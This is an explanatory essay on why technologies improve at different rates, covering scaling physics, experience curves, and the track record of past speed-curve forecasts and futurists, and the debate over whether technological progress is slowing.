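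Another reason is that mechanical parts load one another. A chip's switches draw almost no power from the switches that control them, so each behaves the same in a large circuit as it does alone. A turbine and a propeller have to be designed to match, because the turbine's purpose is to deliver power to the propeller. Whitney calculates that making them as independent as two switches would require a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

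The need to limit weight can also slow improvement. Chip designers can give each element a single job, but a vehicle built that way would be too heavy. The casing of a car's automatic transmission holds the oil, muffles noise, carries loads and keeps the gears in line, so a change that helps with one of these jobs can interfere with another.

Whitney's argument also explains which mechanical devices electronics could replace. Mechanical calculators used power only to represent numbers, so engineers could do the same job electronically with far less power. An aircraft needs power to move people, and electronics cannot remove that need. Whitney predicted in 2002 that machines like aircraft would not become more modular.

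Whitney compared the work of designing machines, not how fast they improve, so his argument is only indirect evidence about rates. The patent counts allow a rough check. The correlation between improvement rates and inverse counts is only 0.22 among the eleven of Basnet and Magee's domains that mainly handle information, and 0.28 among the thirteen that mainly involve energy or heavy machinery. (LEDs, 3D printing and photolithography fit neither group well.) Most of the overall correlation therefore comes from the difference between the two groups. Whitney would expect this, but any other difference between information and power machines could produce the same result. His distinction also can't explain why optical fibre improved so much faster than the electrical cables it replaced, since both carry information.

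### Shrinking chips and speeding vehicles

Making transistors smaller lets a chip hold more of them and makes each one faster. If their length and width both fall by half, four times as many fit on the same area and each can switch about twice as fast, so the chip can do about eight times as many operations per second. Performance is proportional to s⁻³, where s is the size of the smallest features, so A is 3. Shrinking the features by 10% raises performance by 37%.

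Some equipment gains from growing instead. The capacity of a blast furnace rises with its volume, s³, while its cost rises roughly with its surface area, s², so capacity per dollar rises with s. Basnet and Magee cite data from 1974 that fit this well: doubling a furnace's capacity raised its cost by 60%, so each dollar bought 25% more capacity, against a predicted 26%. Here A is only 1. Larger combustion engines also do better, because they lose a smaller share of their heat through their walls. Their power per unit of volume is

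a − b/s

where a and b are constants for power generated and heat lost. The gain from making an engine bigger shrinks as it grows, so A for a large engine is well below 1.

The full expression gives a mixed result for chips and engines. With A set to 3 for chips and 1 for engines, and keyword counts of 156 for chips and 169 for engines, it predicts that chips improve 3.2 times as fast. The measured ratio is 6.4. A smaller A for engines would close the gap, but the measured rate for chips counts transistors per chip, which depends only on area, so A for chips should be 2. This lowers the prediction to 2.2. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that two domains are too few for a rigorous test, which would need reliable exponents for at least ten.

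The exponent A can also change. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, so chips got faster without getting much hotter. By the mid-2000s they could no longer lower it enough, and clock frequencies levelled off. Without gains in switching speed, A for operations per second falls from 3 to 2, which cuts the improvement rate in Basnet and Magee's expression by a third.

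For a vehicle trying to go faster, scaling works in the opposite direction. At high speed, air resistance rises with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube:

P ∝ v³

Doubling the speed of a car or train thus takes about eight times the power. Speed rises only with the cube root of power, so A is 1/3. The power of combustion engines per kilogram grew with a k of 0.057. A third of that is 0.019, close to the k of 0.021 for Lienhard's record speeds for land transport. The match is partly luck, because the two series cover different periods and designers also made vehicles more streamlined, but it suggests why good progress in engines produced slow progress in speed. Aircraft did better by climbing into thinner air, until they neared the speed of sound.

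Transport also can't benefit much from miniaturization. Engineers can represent a bit of information with less and less material and energy, but a passenger still needs a seat. In communication, miniaturization improves the electronics at each end of a link, and halving the width of a mobile network's cells fits four times as many into a city. But it doesn't shorten the distance between London and New York, so we would expect capacity to grow rapidly and long-distance latency to change little, which is what happened.

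The physics of scaling is well established for particular devices, but it is unclear how much of the difference between domains it explains. In 2020, Singh and colleagues, including Magee, still described both scaling and interactions between parts as conjectured causes.

### Production, demand and time

Different rates could also come from the market. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit is

c = B·Z^(−b)

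where Z is cumulative production, B is a constant and b measures how strongly experience lowers cost. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that Z = Z0·exp(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = B·Z0^(−b)·exp(−bgt)

Everything before the exponential is constant, so cost falls exponentially with time, with a growth constant of −bg. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. It explains why Wright's law and the generalized Moore's law usually give the same forecast, and it gives one reason why rates differ. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, b is 0.32. A product with g = 0.05 then gets 1.6% cheaper each year, and one with g = 0.40 gets 12% cheaper, even though both have the same experience curve. Once yearly output stops growing, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last, so cost falls more slowly.

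Demand can strengthen the effect. Let ε be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, h the growth in demand from all other causes, and a the fall in cost that would happen without any experience. Production then grows at g = h + εk, where k is the rate at which cost falls, and k = a + bg. Solving the two equations gives

k = (a + bh)/(1 − bε)

With a = 0.02, h = 0.03 and b = 0.32, cost falls by about 3.5% a year if ε is 0.5 and about 8% if ε is 2. Communication should therefore improve faster if people respond to cheaper data by using much more of it. When the owners of the 1866 Atlantic cable halved their price, traffic rose about 2.2-fold, which implies an ε of about 1.1. Cheaper travel also attracts more customers, but each has limited time to travel.

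The same equations show how easily experience curves can mislead. Suppose that experience has no effect on cost (b = 0), while a and h are both 0.05 and ε is 1. Cost falls by 5% a year for reasons other than experience, and production grows by 10% a year, with half of that growth due to the falling price. A researcher who plotted cost against cumulative production would see cost fall by 29% with each doubling of cumulative production and might attribute the fall to experience.

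Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed to win, largely regardless of price, so falling costs were not the main cause of rising output. Orders also surged and then dropped, which broke the usual link between cumulative production and time. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had collapsed by the following spring, but the labour needed to build each car kept falling.

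The researchers estimated how far costs fell with each product's own cumulative production and how far they fell simply with time. They did this for three sets of data:

| Measure | Coverage | Fall per doubling of production | Additional fall per month | Share of decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Cost per unit | 523 military products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
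| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes that experience and outside progress contributed about equally to falling costs in wartime production. This is the best evidence that production itself lowers costs, since most earlier studies could not separate the two effects. For contract prices, however, the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend. The labour result held up better, but firms were also buying machinery, which reduces the labour needed per unit without necessarily reducing its total cost. Wartime factories also mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while a long improvement trend usually spans many designs.

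The study covers the cost of building transport vehicles, not their speed. More production can make an aircraft cheaper without making it faster, which fits a period when fares kept falling while cruising speeds stayed flat. The evidence on communication is limited. The contract data include the Army's Signal Corps, which bought radios and other communication equipment, but its record alone was too noisy to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

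Production can't be the whole explanation, because some technologies improve substantially before anyone sells them. Benson and Magee also found no correlation between a domain's improvement rate and its number of patents, which suggests that inventors' effort alone doesn't set the pace either.

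## How did past forecasts that extended speed curves turn out?

Forecasters extended curves of speed and power long before anyone measured improvement rates across many technologies. Those who extended an accelerating curve decades ahead predicted events that never happened. Forecasters who expected the curves to level off were more accurate about passenger travel, but the best known of them also thought that communication and computers would improve little further.

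### Adams and the shrinking phases

The American historian Henry Adams finished one of the earliest of these forecasts on New Year's Day 1909. In the essay, printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he compared history to a substance that changes from ice to water to steam. He suggested that human thought had spent many thousands of years in a religious phase and then entered a mechanical one around 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. He thought electricity and radium were pushing it into a third.

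To date the next changes, Adams borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity. He supposed that the average speed of each phase was the square of the speed before it. Turned round to apply to time, this means that each phase lasts the square root of the previous one:

| Phase | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, or about 17.5 years | 1917 |
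| Ethereal | √17.5, or about 4 years | 1921 |

Adams predicted that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He added that the mechanical phase might last another hundred years. The next two phases would then take 20 and about 4.5 years, which moves the limit to about 2025.

Adams's arithmetic fails because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the electric phase would last five years and the limit would come in 1905. Counting in decades puts the limit in 1978. The series also has no final date, because the phases after the four-year one would last about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, getting ever closer to one year each. Adams got a final date by stopping at the ethereal phase.

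His evidence for acceleration was loose too. He thought that society's power, by any scientific measure, had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. World coal output, one of the faster-growing measures, rose less than a hundredfold.

Thought did not reach its limit in 1921, and by then physicists were abandoning the ether, the invisible medium after which Adams had named his last phase. The later date has also passed, but that forecast is harder to prove wrong because Adams said the result might be either a very long standstill or human control of cosmic forces.

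### The Air Force curve of 1953

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, reported the best-known success of a speed curve. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), he described a chart that members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research had drawn in 1953. It showed top speeds rising from walkers and horses to trains, aircraft and rockets. The speed of each mode of travel levelled off, but a faster mode always replaced it, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. According to Stine, officers used the chart to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards.

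Sputnik reached orbit on 4 October 1957, and a Soviet probe reached escape velocity in January 1959. If Stine reported the forecast correctly, it was remarkably good. But the claim rests on his word, and he made it after the outcome was known. He worked closely with a former head of the office, so he was well placed to know but not disinterested. The officers also had a motive to favour an early date, because they drew the chart to persuade the Air Force to "get moving" on space flight.

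Other records from the period show the idea was less daring than it sounds. In March 1948 a panel of civilian scientists told the Defense Department that an Earth satellite was clearly feasible, but advised against building one yet because nobody had found a use that would justify the cost. In 1955 the United States announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958, and the Soviet Union soon announced similar plans. By 1953 engineers largely knew how to reach orbit, and the date depended on when a government would pay. These records make the forecast plausible, but they don't confirm that anyone made it.

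The forecast also doesn't specify whether the vehicle would carry people. The prediction of 1957 was right for uncrewed vehicles but more than three years early for people, since nobody flew at orbital speed until Yuri Gagarin in April 1961. Stine's history is mostly about people, including walkers, riders and pilots.

### Near-infinite speed by 1982

Stine then extended the curve himself. He noticed it bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which meant that the growth rate was rising. When he carried it forward, it became vertical, so he concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He admitted he had no idea how, but inferred that a new kind of space drive had to be only a few years away.

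No such drive appeared. In 1982 the human speed record was still Apollo 10's from 1969, just under 40,000 km/h.

A curve like Stine's can be written as

v(t) = v0 × ((T − t0)/(T − t))^a

where v0 is the speed at the starting date t0, T is the date at which speed becomes infinite, and a sets the steepness. Its growth constant is a/(T − t), which rises without limit as T approaches. Stine gave no formula, but a stand-in shows why a forecast can work for four years and fail over twenty. The fastest American rocket before 1953 had reached about 8,300 km/h, and orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h. The three curves below all start from 8,300 km/h in 1953 with the same growth constant, 0.28:

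| Curve | Speed in 1957 | Speed in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite in 1982 (a = 8.2) | 28,000 km/h | 122 million km/h |
| Exponential | 25,700 km/h | 2.4 million km/h |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 40,000 km/h | 20,900 km/h | 39,900 km/h |

In 1957 the curves are still close together. Even the logistic curve reaches orbital speed by early 1959, so Sputnik could not show which curve was right. By 1973 the first two curves differ by a factor of about 50, and the first passes the speed of light in 1975.

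Physics also explains why rockets stopped getting much faster. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, the rocket's gain in speed is

Δv = u × ln(m0/m1)

where m0 is its mass at take-off and m1 is its mass when the fuel runs out. With an exhaust speed of 3 km per second, typical of the 1950s, a gain of 8 km per second requires 14 kg at take-off for each kilogram left at the end. A gain of 16 km per second requires 207 kg, and 32 km per second requires about 43,000 kg. Better fuels and multiple stages help, but each doubling of speed still squares the mass ratio. The 1957 forecast needed only a larger version of a known machine, while the 1982 forecast needed one that nobody had invented. The United States did test nuclear rocket engines in the 1960s, but it cancelled the programme in 1973 without flying one.

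Stine's data made the acceleration look smoother than it was. He gave ships a top speed of 40 mph (64 km/h) in 1800, well above anything the fastest clippers later reached. He also started the railway at 10 mph (16 km/h) in 1830, although the *Rocket* had already reached 47 km/h. His first two points, a walker in 30,000 BC and a horse in 2000 BC, are 28,000 years apart, and almost any modern growth looks explosive after such a long flat stretch.

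Stine thought that every trend curve he knew of would become vertical before 2000. One implied that people born after that year would live forever, barring accidents. Another implied that by 1981 a single person would command as much energy as the Sun produces. All of humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun's output is roughly 20 trillion times that. A third suggested that by 1970 computers might have as many circuits as the human brain, which he put at four billion. A single processor first had that many transistors around 2012, some forty years later than the curve suggested. In *PREDICTION*, Sullivan (1996) called the essay's speed forecast deeply flawed but credited Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing.

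Alvin Toffler used a similar series in *Future Shock* (1970), a bestseller about the stress of rapid change. The series ran from 100 mph trains in the 1880s to spacecraft at 18,000 mph, and Toffler wrote that recent progress on a graph "would leap vertically off the page". The human speed record had been set in 1969 and would stand for decades.

### Envelope curves

Robert Ayres, an American physicist, gave the method a more careful form in *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). He drew an envelope curve, which allows for a ceiling on what each device can do. He justified extending the envelope by arguing that specialists tend to be too cautious, because they can see the limits of today's machine but not the machine that will replace it. An envelope also need not become vertical, since a forecaster can bend it towards a known limit such as the speed of light.

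This approach avoids Stine's worst mistake, but it still depends on a successor technology arriving. From the *Rocket* in 1829 to Apollo 10 in 1969, the human speed record grew by an average of 4.9% a year. Extending the envelope at that rate puts the record at about 620,000 km/h in 2026 and at the speed of light around 2181, but the actual record has hardly moved since 1969.

NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 km/h in 2024, slightly ahead of the envelope's line, but it carried no one and got most of its speed by falling towards the Sun. The envelope's success after 1969 therefore depends on whether the series counts uncrewed spacecraft and speed supplied by gravity, which a forecaster has to decide in advance. The Livingston plot of accelerator energies supports the method better.

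### Platt's plateaus

John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, drew the opposite conclusion from the same steep curves. In *The Step to Man*, published in *Science*, Platt (1965) argued that humanity was passing through a single period of upheaval, like adolescence, and that many of its fastest changes were about to level off. He thought the question of how long travel could keep getting faster was easy, "because it is finished".

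He reasoned that travellers leave the ground at about 100 mph (160 km/h) and enter orbit at about 17,000 mph, where air travel ends. He also thought that jets had already produced most of the social effects of fast transport. Sailing round the world had once taken months, and a jet could now reach almost any point in less than a day. Cutting that day to six hours or one hour would not make as great a difference.

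| Subject | Platt in 1965 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger speed | Near its plateau | Airliners have stayed at about 900 km/h, apart from Concorde |
| Land transport | Gives way to aircraft at about 160 km/h | Trains carry passengers at 350 km/h |
| Communication | Little left to do except extend the networks | Delay on short messages changed little, while capacity grew enormously |
| Computers | Designers see a further 10- or 100-fold gain, but not 100,000-fold in 20 years | About 600-fold in 20 years and 100,000-fold in about 30 |
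| Largest bomb | About 100 million tons of TNT, with no need for more | Nobody has tested one larger than the 50-million-ton bomb of 1961 |
| US research spending | Will stay not far above 3% of national resources | Between roughly 2% and 3.5% of GDP |

Platt was largely right about passenger speed, though not entirely for the reasons he gave. He mentioned supersonic airliners that were already being designed and treated orbital speed as the limit, but ordinary passenger speed stopped rising at about a thirtieth of that because going faster cost too much. He was more accurate in predicting that extra speed would be worth little to travellers. His rule for land transport was out of date when it appeared, since Japanese trains had begun running at 210 km/h the previous October.

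On communication, Platt wrote that once people could send sight and sound around the world within two seconds, "there is little further to be done but to extend the networks". He described a plateau "obvious to anyone who thinks about it", but only the transmission delay was near one. On a generous reading, the internet could count as an extension of the networks.

The computer designers were right if we take their statement literally. The fastest machine of 1964, the CDC 6600, could do about 3 million calculations a second, and the Cray-2 of 1985 could do about 1.9 billion. That gain of some 600-fold was well short of 100,000-fold, but at least six times what the designers said was in sight. The full 100,000-fold gain came in the mid-1990s. By 2022 the fastest computer could do more than a billion billion calculations a second, over 300 billion times as many as the CDC 6600.

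Platt took the speed of light as a natural limit on computing that was "no longer very far off". The limit applied to the delay across a machine of a given size. Light takes a billionth of a second to cross 30 cm, so signals between distant parts slow a computer down. But engineers could make the parts smaller and put them closer together, and they could make thousands of processors work at once. The amount of calculation could therefore keep growing long after the delay became important.

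For particle accelerators, the result again depends on the unit. Energies had risen about 100,000-fold in 35 years, and Platt reported that many people doubted another such rise in the next 35 because of the expense. By 2000 the leading machine, the Tevatron near Chicago, had beams of 900 GeV, only 30 times the 30 GeV of the early 1960s. In the stationary-target unit of the Livingston plot, the gain was about 58,000-fold, so by that measure the sceptics were right by a much smaller margin.

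### Extended curves and assumed ceilings

Adams, Stine and Toffler each erred by joining unlike things into one accelerating series and assuming that whatever came next would keep it accelerating. The straight envelope for human speed is less wrong, but it fails for the same reason.

Platt was wrong about communication and computers because he assumed a ceiling. The limits he found were real, but he applied them to the wrong quantity: a limit on how quickly a message can arrive does not restrict how many messages a network can carry. His correct forecasts were mostly about things people had little reason to increase further, such as the size of a bomb. It may be as useful for forecasters to ask whether anyone would pay for an increase as whether physics allows it.

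Early forecasts of space flight were too cautious, though they didn't assume any permanent ceiling. According to the introduction to Stine's essay, soon after Sputnik the director of a Philadelphia planetarium expected a person in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions in early 1958 and predicted the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine predicted 1967. Two years later, *Look* asked again and reported forecasts of 1961 for people in orbit and 1967 to 1969 for the Moon, both correct. By then, both superpowers had crewed programmes under way, which were a better guide for forecasters than any curve of past speeds.

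Predicting change seems to be no safer in general than predicting that things will stay the same. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of change were neither significantly more nor less accurate than predictions of continuity. Experts did no better in their own subjects than other people did. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Platt, for example, doubted that computers could change people's lives as much as they already had, even if they became dramatically more powerful. This was a bigger mistake than anything he reported about their speed.

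### A hundred predictions for 2000

Most forecasters leave too few clear predictions to score, but in *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Kahn was known as a nuclear strategist and had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation where Ayres also worked.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains the scale they used:

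1. A truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. A good prediction that has come true.
3. A prediction that might still come true.
4. Wrong.
5. "What were they thinking?"

About 45% of the forecasts were counted as accurate, meaning their average score was 2 or lower. The forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers scored best. Of the four that scored worst, two were about human hibernation, one was about nuclear explosives for mining, and one was about cheap missile defence.

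The 45% is approximate because the scale mixes whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and three gave it a 3, the average would be 2.4 and the forecast would fail, although most of the judges thought it had come true. If four gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it would pass, although only half thought it had come true.

Kahn and Wiener were still almost certainly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Although this could be read as a weaker claim, Muehlhauser found evidence of their confidence a few pages later, in a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities on which they would accept even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have given the hundred estimates on the main list a higher probability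 than that. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites research in which untrained people answering general-knowledge questions were right 70–80% of the time when they felt 90% sure.

The forecasts may still have been useful despite being overconfident. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred innovations, so we can't tell whether 45% was better than an informed reader would have managed. Usefulness also depends on how obvious the predictions were, since a list of safe ones could have scored 95% without telling people anything they didn't already know.

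### Why scorers disagree

Reviews of other futurists have found very different success rates. Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who commissioned the study, chose these three because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), he reports that Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%. Most of the predictions were for at least thirty years ahead. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), Arb concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

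Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed a different set of well-known futurists, was much harsher. None of those he could score was right more than about 10% of the time. For Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects technological progress to keep accelerating, he counted 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7%. An admirer of Kurzweil had cited the same list as evidence that he was 86% accurate.

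Much of the disagreement concerns near misses. If 40 of 100 predictions are right, 25 are ambiguous or nearly right, and 35 are wrong, dropping the 25 gives an accuracy of 53%, while counting them as wrong gives 40%. Luu objects that Karnofsky dropped near misses along with ambiguous cases, arguing that near misses should count as wrong. He also found that Arb had marked as right some passages that only asked questions or said that something "may well" happen.

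These are fair criticisms, and Karnofsky had a stake in the answer because he was defending his own long-range forecasts about AI. But Luu's method has weaknesses too. He scored the predictions alone, read them very strictly, and chose the good forecasters he used for comparison from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the result. Strict scoring also treats a prediction that came true two years late the same as one that never came true. That makes sense for betting on a date, but less for working out roughly what the world will be like in fifty years.

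A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on how the judges' votes are combined. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Of all their votes, 12% were "true", but when the votes for each prediction were averaged, only three of the 105 predictions were clearly true. Luu prefers averaging because some predictions got more votes than others. Averaging is also strict, since a few dissenting votes are enough to keep a prediction out of the top category.

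Even deciding what counts as a prediction is difficult. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had two AI models extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. The more consistent one found 12 to 17 predictions, depending on the run. In a typical run, ten predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those got the same score. The models' scores were generally harsher than Arb's.

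### Accuracy by field

Comparing fields within a single review avoids many of these problems because the same judges apply the same rule to every field. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions into nine fields. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace as well as infrastructure and transport.

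Albright asks whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable than other fields. The steady trend probably did help, since a forecaster who knew that computing would keep getting cheaper could foresee many of its uses. But Kahn and Wiener's list consisted almost entirely of things that would be invented or become common, and such predictions come true most often in the fields that advance fastest. Someone who expected rapid progress everywhere would have done well on computers and badly on transport without knowing more about either field. The list could have separated these two explanations only if it had predicted how far each technology would get or which advances would not arrive.

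Luck may also account for part of the gap. If each of the nine fields had eleven predictions, about the average for a hundred predictions, and each prediction had a 45% chance of success, the best field would have nine or more correct predictions about one time in eight.

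## Is technological change as a whole slowing down or speeding up?

In the United States, output per hour of work has grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the fifty years before, apart from a burst around 2000. Meanwhile, many technologies kept improving at their old rates, and computing improved enormously. People who believe technological change is slowing down mostly cite the economic record or fields such as air travel, while those who believe it is speeding up mostly cite computing. Both sides can have their facts right, because a field's effect on the whole economy depends on how much time and money people spend on it as well as on how fast it improves.

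### The inventions of 1870–1970

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, makes the best-known case for a slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life in ways that can happen only once. After a house gets running water, for example, no later invention can free its occupants from carrying buckets. In *Interview with Professor Robert Gordon*, he told Elwes that the American house was isolated in 1870 and then became networked as the cities got electricity.

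The economic record fits his account. Gordon's book puts growth in American output per hour at about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, the first rate multiplies output per hour by four and the second by 2.2. The Irish Times' *Third industrial revolution will not transform our lives* attributes the earlier boom mainly to two inventions, electricity and the combustion engine.

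Most of those gains clearly can't recur. Comparable ones could still replace them, even if we can't name them now, since nobody in 1870 could have listed the inventions of the next hundred years. In talks, Gordon shows pictures of a smartphone and a toilet and asks which one people would rather give up. Most would presumably keep the toilet, but that only shows how much they value existing inventions, and a forecast depends on what the next ones will add.

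His account of communication is also too narrow. He told the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2017) that the telegraph created instant communication in 1844 and that people have only refined it since, just as transport has got no faster since the Boeing 707. He is right about airliners and nearly right about the delay on short messages. But the growth in capacity is hard to call a refinement, since the best Atlantic cable carried about 15 trillion times as much information in 2015 as in 1866.

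### Progress outside computing

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that America had picked its "low-hanging fruit", including free land, the easier inventions, and clever children who had never had the chance to study. He often points out that a kitchen from the 1950s had most of what a modern one has. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, holds that progress continued in computing but nearly stopped in physical technology, and he blames much of the slowdown on regulation. His investment firm complained that it had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, the original maximum length of a tweet.

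Computing has advanced the most, but other technologies have advanced too. Physical technologies such as solar cells, batteries and gene sequencing have become much cheaper, and the age-adjusted American death rate from heart disease has fallen by about two-thirds since 1970. Drug development is one of the better examples of slowing progress outside computing. From 1950 to about 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved roughly every nine years.

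Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, was sceptical at first but reached a more careful version of the same view in 2021. He compared broad fields such as manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, information and medicine. In the century before 1970, he found revolutions in several of them at once: electric power, cars and aircraft, synthetic fertiliser, antibiotics, radio and television. Since then he sees only one, the computer revolution in information, which he accepts is as large as any of the earlier ones. In his view, the other fields have mostly seen improvements to existing technology.

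Crawford's count depends on how he divides the fields. Computers, mobile phones and the internet could count as one information revolution or three, and cars and aircraft as one transport revolution or two. Still, someone who disagrees with him needs to name a change in transport or energy since 1970 that matches the arrival of the car or of mains electricity, and there is no obvious example in the rich countries.

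Vaclav Smil makes a different argument, although people often cite him on the same side. In a 2015 column called "Moore's Curse", he warned that rapid progress in chips had given people false expectations of other technologies. He listed rates of improvement he considered normal. Indoor lighting gained 2.6% a year in light per watt between 1881 and 2014, and electricity generation gained about 1.5% a year in efficiency during the twentieth century. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Several of these long averages cover Gordon's great century. If 1.5–3% a year was normal then too, slow progress in these fields since 1970 doesn't indicate a slowdown. Smil's argument is therefore better evidence against expecting acceleration than for stagnation.

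### More researchers for the same progress

A technology can improve at a constant rate and still be getting harder to improve. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers gives an estimate of the number of researchers. Chip density has kept growing at about 35% a year, in line with Moore's law, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate has stayed about the same, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8% a year.

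Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. Across the economy, it halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double that often to keep growth steady. José Luis Ricón notes on his blog, Nintil, that a follow-up study using the same method outside the United States also found a decline.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions why exponential growth should be treated as the normal case. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense as the original, so the next doubling adds about 33 million times as many transistors as the first did. If this takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, each researcher is nearly two million times as productive as one was then, measured by transistors added.

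Both descriptions are arithmetically correct. The one that Bloom and colleagues use is more helpful for forecasting, because it identifies a condition that a straight line on a logarithmic chart conceals: the line stayed straight only because the number of researchers kept growing. Suppose the number stopped growing, and research productivity continued to depend in the same way on how dense chips already were. After t years, the growth rate would be

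35% / (1 + 0.068t)

It would fall to half its old level in about 15 years and to a quarter in about 44. Progress would continue but would no longer be exponential.

### Accelerating returns

Smil recounts a conversation from the late 1940s in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress approaching an "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a law of accelerating returns, claiming that even the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially and that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In 2005 he dated the singularity to 2045.

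The 20,000 years come from assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, ten decades add up to

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

With smooth doubling the total is nearer 15,000, but the larger problem is that a "year of progress" has no unit. In computing, the unit could be a year's growth in calculations per dollar, and Nagy, Farmer and their colleagues found shrinking doubling times there, which supports Kurzweil. For the whole economy, the obvious unit is a year's growth in output per hour. If that growth had doubled every decade from 2% a year in 2000, it would now be about 12%, but it is still about 2%.

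Kurzweil argues that other fields speed up once they become information technologies, as biology did when researchers learned to read genes. Sequencing did become cheaper very quickly, but the number of new drugs per dollar kept falling through the first decade of cheap sequencing, because drugs also have to pass trials in people, which take years.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues for optimism without relying on a mathematical law. Scientists give engineers new methods and get new instruments in return. The telescope and the microscope opened up whole fields, and Mokyr expects fast computers and gene sequencing to do the same. He answers Cowen's argument about low-hanging fruit by saying that science also brings harder discoveries within reach.

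AI is now the best support for Mokyr's view. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites three examples of AI speeding up research: work on protein structures, on AI's own code, and on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The findings on research productivity partly counter Mokyr's view, since they suggest that each improvement in research tools has taken more effort than the last. That could change if AI supplies much of the research effort, because the number of researchers would no longer limit how much research is done.

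### What the technical records show

Ricón thought economists should look at the machines themselves. In *No Great Technological Stagnation*, a 2016 post on Nintil, he collected dozens of charts, including Koh and Magee's energy series, on coal boilers, solar panels, car fuel efficiency, trains, fusion experiments and many other technologies. Some technologies had levelled off, notably aircraft speed, and the cost of developing a drug had risen. But he found no general change of pace around 1970, when the economic slowdown began.

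This is strong evidence against the specific claim that engineers everywhere ran out of improvements at about the same time. It is also consistent with the longer series, in which progress sped up in some technologies and slowed down in others, at different dates. Engine power per dollar stalled long before 1970, for example, while batteries began improving faster after 1970.

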